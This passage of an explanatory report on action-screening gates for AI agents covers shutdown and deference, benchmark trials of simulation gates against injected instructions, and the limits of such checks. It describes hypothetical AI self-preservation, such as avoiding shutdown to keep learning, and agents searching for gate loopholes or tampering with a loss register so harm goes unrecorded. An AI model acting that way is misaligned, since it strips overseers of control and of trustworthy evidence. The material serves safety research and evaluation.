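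In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

### Obedience under a wrong model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from a series of orders. If the robot's model is right, acting on its average estimate of those preferences does at least as well, in expectation, as following every order, and does better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. As the robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

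The results change when the model is wrong. In simulations, robots whose models left out something the person cared about obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still helped. For example, an office agent whose model includes disk space and speed but not audits might find no preferences that make "keep the logs" the best order, and so ignore it. Milli and colleagues advise designers to include more features and to err on the side of obedience.

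They also propose a trial period in which the robot follows every order while checking how well its model explains them. If the model does badly, the robot stays obedient. This helped robots whose models were missing features, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault that the trial can't detect. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. During the trial it believes it predicts the person's choices perfectly, and afterwards it chooses the bad action every time.

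Carey's main example is a programming error. A risky action is worth 2 to the person if a hidden parameter θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two values are equally likely. A safe action is worth 1, and shutting down is worth 0. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot score the risky action at 54 instead of −50 when θ is 1. The robot is still properly uncertain about θ, but it prefers the risky action whether θ is 0 or 1, so learning more about θ can't make it shut down. The resulting losses make the game's average value to the person negative.

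Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown command raises the achievable average to 0.9, unless the robot can avoid the situation where the command works. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't help, because it then shuts down even when it is working properly. Making it indifferent between shutting down and continuing fails if avoiding the button brings even a small gain.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that, under four conditions, a value-learning agent will shut down when it should. One condition is that people never request an unnecessary shutdown, and another is that the agent knows what people have observed. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on much less, ideally on a small, verified module that can override the rest of the system and that the system has no incentive to remove. A gate separate from the proposer partly fits this description, but a gate that relies on a large learned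 world model is neither small nor easy to verify. The system would still need a plain stop mechanism outside the gate.

### Fully updated deference

Even without a programming error, the agent may lose its reason to defer as it learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI with three equally probable accounts of what people value. Suppose a compromise between them is worth 0.4, people acting on their real values would achieve 0.7, and the AI could achieve 1 if it knew those values. Shutting down and leaving things to people is better than the compromise. But the AI would do better still by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it knows their values, and then acting on them.

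An AI that expects to learn this much could resist shutdown before it has learned anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their game, where the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Arbital also considers making the AI believe that it can't learn people's values by watching them. But this would undermine the AI's reason for deferring to people, which is that their behaviour reflects what they value.

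Defenders of the approach reply that if the AI's prior includes people's real values and it learns correctly, it will end up with the right values, and any shutdown it resists would have been a mistake. On this view, the problem is a wrong prior, not the learning. That seems correct, but it doesn't make deference an adequate safety measure, because people want an off switch mainly for cases where the prior or the learning is wrong. Uncertainty about values can make an agent cooperative while it still has a lot to learn, but the gate's power to block an action shouldn't depend on that uncertainty.

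### Handing over to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter combine worst-case planning with a *mentor*, a person or known safe policy that can act in the agent's place. The agent considers just enough of its most probable world models to cover a fixed share of the posterior, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, it samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its posterior and estimates the reward the mentor would get. The mentor acts if this estimate exceeds the worst-case reward of the agent's plan by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case reward is zero.

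Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of handing over to the mentor approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause an event that has never happened, even if nobody has described the event to it. The proof considers a world model that makes the same predictions as the true one until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Observations made before the event can't distinguish the two models, so the agent keeps considering the one that predicts zero reward. It then picks another action or hands over to the mentor.

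The probability that the agent ever causes the event first is at most

(1 − s) / (c × w)

where s is the share of the posterior that the agent considers, w is the prior of the true model, and c is the rival's prior divided by w. If w = 0.1 and c = 0.01, keeping this probability below 5% requires s to be above 0.99995. Letting the mentor take the early actions can help by increasing the weight on the true model.

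Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor asked to approve actions may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence that the mentor would never have taken. Having the mentor act instead avoids that problem, provided the mentor is safe. But the guarantee covers all new events, harmless or harmful, so the agent may hand over many ordinary tasks. It also gives no protection against repeating a harm that has already happened. The results hold only if the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the agent's hypotheses, and they put no limit on how long the agent may take to perform well. The exact method also takes too much computation to use in general. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies a simpler rule, in which the agent acts by itself in situations close to those it has already asked about and asks for help in others.

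### What no gatekeeper can certify

Even with complete information about the office, a gate would fail on some programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads a program and decides whether it may run. The program can perform any computation and has no time limit, but every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The paper examines three requirements: never perform a forbidden operation, never let the public output depend on a secret, and always answer eventually.

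For each requirement, Pérez-Acle proves that no pair of finite rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones, can cover every program correctly. If the requirement is that a program never performs a forbidden operation, a rulebook can cover every program that breaks it, because running such a program long enough reveals the operation, but no rulebook can cover every program that complies. For the other two requirements, neither rulebook can be complete.

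The proof uses programs such as one that checks even numbers above 2 in turn and deletes the logs if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Certifying every safe program of this general kind would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed that this is impossible.

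With a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer the question by running the program in a sandbox until the limit. However, any checker that is always right must take almost that long on some programs. To show this, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict.

Randomness doesn't remove the limits. A randomised gatekeeper that must never admit a forbidden program can do no more than a deterministic one that may search forever. A randomised classifier also can't give the right verdict with probability at least 2/3 on *every* program, because someone could then convert it into a deterministic classifier that is always right, which is impossible.

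The theorem sets no lower limit on the average error, so a probabilistic gate could err rarely or often on the actions that agents really propose. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs. Of those whose behaviour could be determined, 1.6% were unsafe, and running the programs for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. But programs written to defeat a particular checker succeeded whenever the checker stopped before the time limit.

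The theorem limits the oracle that Bengio and colleagues assume. If the proposed action is an arbitrary script with no time limit, no algorithm can always calculate the exact probability that it causes harm. The forbidden operation in the theorem is a specified event, so the result doesn't concern whether a backup exists or who needs the logs.

A gatekeeper can still meet its obligations if it can check programs against a list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. An office could allow only loop-free scripts made up of a few approved commands. It could also let other scripts start and check each deletion before it happens, as long as stopping the script at that point is safe.

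## Trials of simulation gates on language-model agents

In 2026, researchers tested several gates that predict the consequences of a language-model agent's action before it runs. Chen and colleagues presented SafePred in February. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained gate called VANGUARD, and *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster one. All three use a single predictor rather than a posterior over hypotheses, and their criteria for harm come from written policies or labelled examples.

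| Gate | Predictor | Source of its account of harm | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred | A prompted language model | Written policies | A risk score and advice |
| DreamGuard | A small recurrent network | Runs with hazardous steps labelled | Two risk scores |
| VANGUARD | A specially trained language model | Labels written by GPT-5.5 | Safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe |

Lin and colleagues' "posterior" describes the current state of a task under one fixed network. It doesn't compare different accounts of how the world works.

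Such a gate might give the log deletion a risk score of 0.3, but nobody could trace that score to a 0.05 chance that there is no backup and a 0.4 chance that people need the logs. The trials therefore can't show whether a Bayesian gate would work, but they do test two things every simulation gate needs: accurate predictions of harm and a way of acting on them that makes the agent safer.

### SafePred

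SafePred checks agents that operate a computer through its screen.

1. A language model extracts rules from safety documents and merges duplicates. Chen and colleagues add a general rule that every action must serve the user's goal.
2. A second prompt turns a language model into the world model. It receives the rules, the task, the agent's plan, a text description of the screen, the last seven steps and the proposed action, and predicts what will change on the screen.
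3. The world model also describes how the action will affect the rest of the task, such as whether it will create an obstacle that nobody can remove. SafePred doesn't simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long rollouts unreliable on changing or hostile screens.
4. The world model lists the rules that the action would break, and a fixed formula converts the list into a risk score.
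5. If the score is at or below a threshold, the action runs. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a maximum number of attempts.

In one case, the world model predicted that an agent running a script with administrator rights would enter a placeholder password at the password prompt, which could expose the password in logs. After the warning, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for a person to enter the password.

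Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark and 84 web tasks from the WASP benchmark, using GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. The WASP tasks and some of the OS-Harm tasks contain hostile instructions planted in what the agent reads. The other OS-Harm tasks give the agent opportunities to cause harm on its own.

| Protection | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed |
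|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Rules shown to the agent | 92% | 17% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard, a reactive gate | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred did best on every measure, but the results provide little evidence about delayed harm, which is the main reason to simulate. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks. The agent followed the rules in 41 of these without protection and in all 44 with SafePred. It also followed them in all 44 with the general safety prompt, but completed only one of the tasks. Chen and colleagues report that the agent completed 35% of the long-term tasks with SafePred, but this is the figure for all 100 tasks. Their other results imply that it completed 11 of the 44, one more than without protection.

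The improvement on WASP is much larger, but Chen and colleagues class all of its risks as short-term. Better advice may explain part of the improvement, because when they asked gates only to label recorded actions as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. Chen and colleagues also took SafePred's rules from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, an advantage that an office might not have.

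SafePred's main failure was treating hostile text on the screen as a general warning, whether or not it posed a real danger. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to unclear policies. A rule against deleting "important records" would cause similar trouble in the office, because the world model could correctly predict the loss of the logs without determining whether the rule covers them.

### DreamGuard

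Asking a large language model to check every action is slow. Lin and colleagues measured 7 to 19 seconds per check for SafePred, compared with an average of 25 milliseconds for DreamGuard.

DreamGuard uses a frozen language model to convert the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A recurrent network keeps a fixed-size summary of the task so far, called a *latent state*, and predicts how the action will change it. Because the summary doesn't grow, checks don't slow down as the task gets longer. Lin and colleagues trained the network first to predict observations, then to recognise risk.

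The network produces two scores from the predicted state. The immediate-hazard score estimates whether the proposed action is itself hazardous, and the prefix-risk score estimates whether the task is heading towards a hazard. During training, the target for the prefix-risk score is 1 at the hazardous step and the step before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and zero before that. DreamGuard smooths the prefix-risk score over recent steps and combines it with the immediate-hazard score. It blocks the action if the immediate-hazard score reaches one threshold, and puts it on hold if the combined score reaches another.

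Lin and colleagues set the thresholds by recording the highest score in each safe run and choosing a value that only a share α of these scores would exceed. With 99 safe runs and α = 0.05, for example, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. A new safe run then has at most about a 5% chance of exceeding it, provided it comes from the same kind of tasks. This method, called *split-conformal calibration*, limits false alarms but not missed harms, so it cannot replace the bounds of Bengio and colleagues.

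The thresholds transferred poorly between benchmarks. On SafetyDrift, which supplied the training and calibration data, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. On AgentDojo, which tests agents against hostile instructions, it caught 76.9% and raised false alarms on 29.4%.

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened an average of 3.6 steps before the first hazard. The training targets don't mark any risk that early, so the network may partly be recognising risky kinds of tasks instead of predicting the hazardous step.

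Lin and colleagues also tested gates on a live GPT-5.1 agent with simulated tools, using 48 unsafe cases and 52 harmless ones.

| Gate | Safety rate on unsafe cases | Harmless cases completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.75% | 94.23% |
| SafePred | 41.67% | 67.31% |
| TS-Guard, a reactive gate | 66.67% | 90.38% |
| DreamGuard | 72.92% | 90.38% |

DreamGuard beat TS-Guard by three cases. With only 48 unsafe cases, DreamGuard's true safety rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 83%. SafePred did much worse than in its own paper, which suggests that its results depend heavily on the agent, the tasks or the policies. For this test, Lin and colleagues set α to 0.6, which nominally allows false alarms on 60% of safe runs. The agent still completed 90% of the harmless cases, so α was a poor guide to how often the gate would interfere with harmless tasks.

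Lin and colleagues also tested DreamGuard without the step that predicts the next state, scoring the current state instead. On ASSE-Security, the benchmark that supplied the live cases, DreamGuard caught nearly the same share of unsafe runs (76.1%, down from 77.2%), but false alarms rose from 9.8% to 25.4%. Prediction therefore helped mainly by reducing false alarms.

### Does prediction make agents safer?

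A gate that predicts poorly can still improve safety, for instance by blocking so many actions that the agent does little. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared three settings. In the first, the agent receives no predictions. In the second, it can query a world model about a proposed action but may ignore the prediction. In the third, a gate checks proposed actions, blocks those whose predicted risk is too high, and checks each revised proposal. The world model follows SafePred's design.

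Four models served as agents, and in the main comparison each was also its own world model. The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, which tests whether agents stay within limits on tools, files and information in workflows such as filing a compliance report. The household tasks came from IS-Bench, where a simulated robot must do chores safely, such as cleaning an electric fan. Each cell below gives the results for no prediction, optional predictions and the gate, in that order.

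| Agent | Digital tasks: safety score | Digital tasks: completion score | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 24.2% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 20.0% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 28.9% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 22.0% / 26.0% |

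On the digital tasks, the gate raised all four agents' safety scores by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but two agents also completed noticeably less. On the household tasks, it helped only Gemini.

Some of these differences are probably chance. Zhao and colleagues report three separate baselines for the Qwen agent without predictions, with safety scores ranging from 76.8 to 78.8, so a two-point change on the digital tasks may be chance. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of safe completion fell from 27.5% to 22.0%, but the optional predictions can't have caused the drop because the agent never used them. Only two of the gate's effects on household tasks are larger than that 5.5-point drop, Gemini's gain of 12.6 points and GLM's loss of 7.1.

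When predictions were optional, agents requested them in 25–47% of the digital tasks. The agents usually changed their next action after a prediction, but at most 20% of the recorded changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

The gate also raised average token use per task, from about 135,000 to 850,000 on the digital tasks (6.31 times as much) and from about 45,000 to 141,000 on the household tasks (3.15 times as much). Each refusal adds another proposal and another check, and each check includes the history and the policies again.

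### Predictions further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven world models on recorded runs, without a gate. Each model received the history and a proposed action, and had to predict whether that action or a specific later one would break a rule. The digital tests covered up to six actions and the household tests up to three.

*Recall*, the share of risky actions that a model identified, often fell sharply after the first action while overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. When most actions are safe, missing the risky ones barely lowers accuracy. But Qwen-AgentWorld's recall stayed comparatively stable when it predicted later actions directly, and some models' recall recovered at later steps.

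Part of this decline may occur because the agent is hard to predict. To identify a violation five actions later, a model has to guess what the agent will do in between. Deleting the log folder poses a different problem, because the harm from that one action comes later, when an auditor asks for the logs. The test scores each action by whether it breaks a rule, so it doesn't measure how well a model predicts the delayed effects of one action.

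Xiong and colleagues tested how early VANGUARD could detect danger by giving it only the first part of each run. Averaged over three benchmarks, attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time when VANGUARD had a quarter of the run, 17.5% when it had half, and 7.2% when it had all of it. On LPS-Bench, which tests long plans, the rate was 49.8% with a quarter of the run and 7.5% with all of it.

### Corrupted predictions

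Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of a prediction matters by altering what the gate and the agent received. The table shows some of the results for the Qwen agent on the digital tasks.

| What the gate and agent received | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
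| Result from a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

When the explanation was irrelevant, such as a note that the workspace contains several folders, safety was still higher than with a normal prediction. But completion fell by 10.5 points because the agent no longer received useful advice on what to change.

The prediction may still have been useful. Zhao and colleagues tried five kinds of corruption, and four of them, including the irrelevant explanation, left the world model's original risk judgement in place. That judgement might account for the remaining safety gain, since the irrelevant explanation can't. The results also differed between agents. For Gemini, three of these four corruptions lowered both safety and completion.

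Only the inverted prediction made the gate block actions that the world model rated safe and allow those it rated risky. Since most actions are safe, the gate blocked most of the work. The agent completed very little and had few chances to break a rule, which explains the safety score of 90.1. Under the same conditions, Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion.

Xiong and colleagues found better evidence that the content of predictions matters. VANGUARD writes a short summary of what it predicts will happen, then judges whether the run is safe. Its training rewards summaries that match what happened next and lead to correct judgements. When the researchers made it judge without a summary, the average rate of successful attacks rose from 7.2% to 12.3%, but that might be simply because it was trained to use one. When they instead replaced its summary with a true account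 of what happened next, the rate fell to 5.2%. Only the content of the summary changed in that comparison, so a gate trained to use predictions can benefit from better ones. The world models in the online tests by Zhao and colleagues had no such training.

### Why safe actions don't add up to a safe task

In another test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the world model's prediction with the actual result of running the proposed action in a sandbox. This removes most of the prediction error for the next step, but it helped only one of the three agents tested. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, while Qwen's was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, and GLM's hardly changed.

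A sandbox result covers only one step from one starting point, and only the rules that the test checks. In the office, deleting the logs is harmless while a backup survives. Deleting that backup an hour later may also pass if the test doesn't check whether the originals still exist, and the two approved actions would together destroy every copy.

Agents may also rely too much on a favorable result. In one digital task, an agent prepared a compliance report and queried the world model about filing it. The output showed no violation. The agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

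In a household task, the gate stopped a robot from pouring water beside a live power strip and told it to switch the strip off first. The strip had no working switch in the simulation, so the attempt failed and the robot proposed pouring again. The strip was still live, but this time the world model scored the risk at 0.45, below the 0.7 threshold, so the gate allowed the robot to pour. An office gate could make the same mistake by approving a deletion after the restore test it requested failed to run.

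In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) measured the gap between judging single actions correctly and keeping whole tasks safe. Their gate was reactive, so the results concern checks on single actions in general. The best model correctly classified 79.9% of 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. They then tested it on 45 complete tasks with ordinary requests and hidden opportunities for damage, such as clearing YouTube entries from a browser history that also contains entries the agent should keep.

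Without the gate, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and stopped before finishing the other two. The gate turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that would have been safe. The model's high score on single actions was misleading partly because many of those actions were easy to judge. On actions from the tasks with hidden hazards, the same model was right only half the time.

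Agents can also fail to benefit from a perfect simulator. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of their environment during tasks such as navigation and moving objects. Average success fell for six of the nine, and it fell further when agents had to simulate before acting. Agents that used the simulator more tended to do worse, often because they kept making new plans without progressing. Qian and colleagues suggest using the simulator to compare several possible actions instead of trying to confirm one.

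These trials measured success rather than safety, and they used models from 2025 or earlier. But the problem also matters for a gate that the agent can't bypass, because the agent has to respond to each refusal with a better proposal.

### How to test a gate

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who has to judge a gate, such as the one in the office.

1. **Measure recall separately for immediate and delayed harms.** The test set should include deletions that destroy the only copy at once, deletions that cause trouble at the next restore, and deletions that matter only in next year's audit. The evaluator should report the share that the gate catches in each group, along with its false alarms. None of the cases should come from the material used to train the gate or write its policies. The groups also need to be large. If the gate catches about 73% of harmful cases, estimating that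 rate to within three percentage points takes roughly 840 cases.

2. **Replace the predictions with noise.** One version of the gate should refuse actions at random, as often as the real gate does. If the real gate refuses 5% of actions, the random one will stop only about 5% of the dangerous deletions on their first attempt. If both make the agent equally safe, the improvement comes from interrupting it and not from predicting harm. A second version should keep the real decisions but swap the explanations between actions, which tests whether the advice helps. It is also worth trying a general safety prompt, since that did as well as SafePred at keeping the agent within the rules on the long-term tasks.

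3. **Report completion and cost with safety.** An agent that does nothing will never delete the wrong folder. The report should therefore include the share of tasks completed safely, the tokens and time used, and the number of times the gate interrupted a person.

4. **Score whole tasks.** The evaluator should run the same tasks with and without the gate and inspect the final state of the office's files, including files that the task never mentioned. Counting how many runs changed from unsafe to safe, and how many from safe to unfinished, can reveal effects that cancel out in the averages. Repeating the runs without the gate shows how much the results vary by chance.

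A Bayesian gate would need one more test, because its output is meant to be a probability. The evaluator could collect 1,000 unrelated deletions that the gate gives a 0.02 probability of harm and run them in disposable copies of the office's systems. If the gate's probabilities are accurate, about 20 should destroy something people need. If 40 did, the gate would be underestimating the risk by about half.

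## How search pressure and unreliable reports can defeat the gate

A gate can pass all of these tests and still fail in use, because an agent, unlike the test deletions, responds to the gate's decisions. When the gate refuses a plan, the agent proposes another, and each proposal is another chance for the gate to make a mistake.

### Selection without ill intent

Suppose the office agent generates 1,000 plans for freeing up disk space, each with a true probability of harm of 0.12. The gate's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. On average, the lowest of 1,000 such estimates is about 3.2 standard deviations below the truth, so the safest-looking plan gets an estimate of about 0.02. A gate with a threshold of 0.05 allows it, although every plan is more than twice as risky as the threshold permits. Decision theorists call this effect the *optimiser's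 curse*, and it can arise whenever an agent chooses between options using imperfect estimates, even if the agent has no ill intent.

Retries have the same effect. With these numbers, the gate wrongly allows about 1% of the plans. If the agent keeps proposing plans until one passes, the chance that a harmful plan gets through within 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An evaluator who tested one plan per task would report only the 1% error rate.

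An exact Bayesian gate with the right prior would avoid the optimizer's curse, because it would discount estimates that look too good. Suppose the plans' true risks varied around 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the same as that of the gate's errors. A plan with a raw estimate of 0.02 would then have an expected risk of 0.07, and the gate would reject it. But the prior must fit the plans the agent proposes. A prior based on the clean-ups that staff usually perform could be badly wrong for plans found by a long search.

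### Training against a model

The problem is worse when the search happens during training. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent can practise inside a learned world model. Training rewards whatever scores well there, so the agent may learn behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. If the model wrongly predicted that compressing a damaged archive repairs it, the agent would learn to compress damaged archives.

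A gate creates the same pressure if developers reward the proposer for finishing tasks and a refusal stops it from finishing. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the proposer hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, Bengio compared such loopholes to jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. He said that an agent much more capable than the guardrail could find proposals that the guardrail misjudges, especially if it had learned from past refusals. In his view, a guardrail can't win a fully adversarial contest, because neural networks always make some mistakes.

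### Reducing the pressure

An ensemble helps if its members make different mistakes. Suppose five models must all approve a plan, and each misses 1% of harmful plans. If their errors were independent, all five would miss the same harmful plan once in ten billion cases. But if half of each model's errors were common to all five, the ensemble would miss at least 0.5% of harmful plans, and a search that tried 100 harmful plans would have at least a 39% chance of getting one approved.

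The gate can also penalise uncertainty with a safety margin like the one described earlier. In the disk-space example, a margin of one standard deviation lets a plan pass only if its raw estimate is 0.02 or lower. That cuts the chance of a harmful plan passing within 100 tries from 63% to about 4%. But a plan with a true risk of 0.02 now passes only half the time, down from 84%. The penalty also depends on an accurate estimate of the gate's possible error. In the synchronised backup example, the gate's estimated uncertainty shrank with every check, although its risk estimate stayed wrong.

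A limit on retries doesn't need that knowledge. With five tries, the chance that a harmful plan passes is about 5%. All agents working on the same goal have to share the limit, because 20 agents with five tries each could make 100 attempts. The limit doesn't restrict attempts the proposer made during training.

Developers can therefore keep the gate's verdicts out of the proposer's training, but they can still select for agents that are good at getting past the gate. This happens, for example, if they build 20 versions of an agent and keep the one that completes the most tasks with the gate in place.

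Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his solution is to train the proposer and the guardrail together as one network, to keep the proposer from optimising its plans where the guardrail's harm estimates are uncertain. This removes the contest between them but gives them the same gaps in knowledge. A network that had never learned about synchronised backups could propose the deletion and then approve it. In the same interview, host Rob Wiblin argued that a guardrail built very differently from the agent is valuable even if it is less capable, and Bengio agreed. Until somebody shows that joint training works, an independent gate with a strict retry limit seems the safer choice for an office.

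### When harm goes unrecorded

Search pressure can also act on the evidence the gate learns from. Suppose the gate learns about harm from the office's register of lost files. One hypothesis predicts whether people really lose files they need, and a rival predicts whether the register will show a loss. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out that these hypotheses make identical predictions as long as the register is accurate. Each accurate entry therefore multiplies both posteriors by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. If the prior favours the real-loss hypothesis by 9 to 1, the odds will still be 9 to 1 after 10,000 accurate entries.

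An inaccurate entry makes the problem worse because it can favour the register hypothesis over the real-loss hypothesis. Suppose a deletion destroys files that people need, but the register shows no loss. If the real-loss hypothesis gave that entry a probability of 0.01 and the register hypothesis gave it 0.99, the odds change from 9 to 1 in favour of the real-loss hypothesis to 11 to 1 against it. The gate now mostly predicts what the register will show, so it would rate a harmful action as safe if the register were likely to omit the harm. An agent could then do well by finding unusual situations in which harm goes unrecorded.

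Bengio, Cohen and colleagues offer a partial answer based on the credible set. If the set's cut-off α is small enough, both hypotheses will very probably stay in it until the register first fails. If tampering also counts as harm under the real-loss hypothesis, that hypothesis predicts harm from any action that would tamper with the register. The gate uses the highest prediction in the set, so it blocks the action even though the register hypothesis predicts no harm.

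This could prevent the first act of tampering, which is the most important one to stop because the evidence is still sound then. But it works only if the gate can predict that an action would corrupt the register, and it doesn't help once the register has failed. The register can also fail even if the agent does nothing, for instance if staff stop reporting losses. The office could compare the register with restore tests that the agent can't alter. A mismatch would at least show that the register was no longer reliable.

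### Eliciting latent knowledge

A gate could also predict a loss correctly and still report that the action is safe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 as *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. The aim is for a system to report what it has worked out about the world, even when people would believe a different answer.

Developers can only train a system on questions whose answers they know. On those questions, a system that reports its own predictions gives the same answers as one that predicts what a well-informed person would say. The two differ when people are mistaken, such as after somebody has altered the register, but developers have no correct answers for those cases. Training therefore can't distinguish the two ways of answering, even if the world model is right. This differs from the register example, where the data couldn't distinguish two hypotheses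 about the world.

### Separating claims from facts

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing his Scientist AI, which is meant to report its predictions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues present its safety case, a structured argument that it would be acceptably safe. The argument begins with the training data. Today's language models learn to continue human text, so they may learn to imitate the goals and deceptions in it. Scientist AI would instead treat most text as evidence that somebody made a claim.

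A preprocessing step called *contextualisation* would mark every record as either a communication act or a fact. If an administrator wrote in March that all the backups were working, the record would state only that the administrator wrote this in March, not that the backups worked. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would count as facts.

The predictor also has to learn to estimate whether claims are true, because explaining why somebody made a claim requires it to assign a probability to each possible cause, including the claim's truth. The administrator may have sent the message because the backups work, or because a faulty console showed that they did. After training, people can ask about the backups in the form reserved for facts, and the answer should be the predictor's own estimate instead of a guess at what the administrator would say.

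For the gate, this would keep "the register shows no loss" separate from "nobody lost anything". But the predictor must also understand factual statements as people do. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that it will learn their ordinary meaning because that meaning explains many kinds of evidence at once, including measurements, translations and contradictory claims. They treat this argument as an assumption to test. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, and Bengio named the risk that these meanings drift.

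Bengio argues that, with enough data and computation, the predictor might leave out something it could infer but wouldn't be confidently wrong. He doesn't claim to have solved ELK, but this would be enough for a gate, which can refuse an action whenever the prediction is uncertain. Because a future loss is uncertain, the gate would check whether the probability of that loss under the posterior is below 0.05. That statement is either true or false, even though nobody yet knows whether the loss will happen.

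The argument has two gaps. The network may contain beliefs that its verbal answers can't express, as Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge. It may also be overconfident on unusual questions, which come up more often when an agent searches through many plans. If the network were confidently wrong about one plan in 10,000, an ordinary agent would seldom propose such a plan, but an agent that tried 10,000 varied plans would have a 63% chance of hitting at least one.

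### Training that ignores the effects of predictions

Training could teach a predictor to mislead people if it rewarded the effects of the predictor's answers. Suppose developers rewarded a gate for making few errors after deployment. The gate could score well by predicting harm in difficult cases, because the office would block the action and never find out whether the prediction was wrong. A more capable predictor might try to make the world easier to predict, or influence people to give it more computing power.

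Scientist AI's training is meant to avoid this through *consequence invariance*. The predictor learns only from a fixed set of past data, and its score depends only on how close its answers are to the posterior given those data. It can learn to predict the consequences of releasing an answer, but nothing in its training rewards it for causing them. If the office later records what happened, developers can add the records to the data for a new training run.

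The formal definition uses a shuffle σ, which exchanges possible futures that the prior treats as equally probable and leaves the past unchanged. If Q is a predictor, σQ is the predictor that gives the corresponding answers after the shuffle. The training score J must then satisfy

J(σQ) = J(Q)

and each training step must treat Q and σQ alike. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is unchanged by every such shuffle. They don't require this of a partly trained predictor, whose errors will rarely be symmetrical.

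In the researchers' example, a number moves up or down one step at a time, and the released predictions influence it. A predictor that is unchanged when up and down swap places can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would also have to steer it towards −5. But it could still steer the number towards zero, because the swap leaves zero unchanged. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the situation has, and the researchers say invariance is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

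The requirement also conflicts with normal product development, because an office that tried several gates and kept the one with the fewest incidents would be choosing a predictor based on its effects. Developers could still compare gates on fixed historical data, but they would have to give up choosing gates by their results in use, which is one of the most natural ways to improve a product.

### Predictions that change what they predict

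Even a predictor with no stake in the outcome can influence it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gives the example of people asking a trusted AI who will win an election. If enough people vote for whichever candidate it names, either answer would turn out to be correct.

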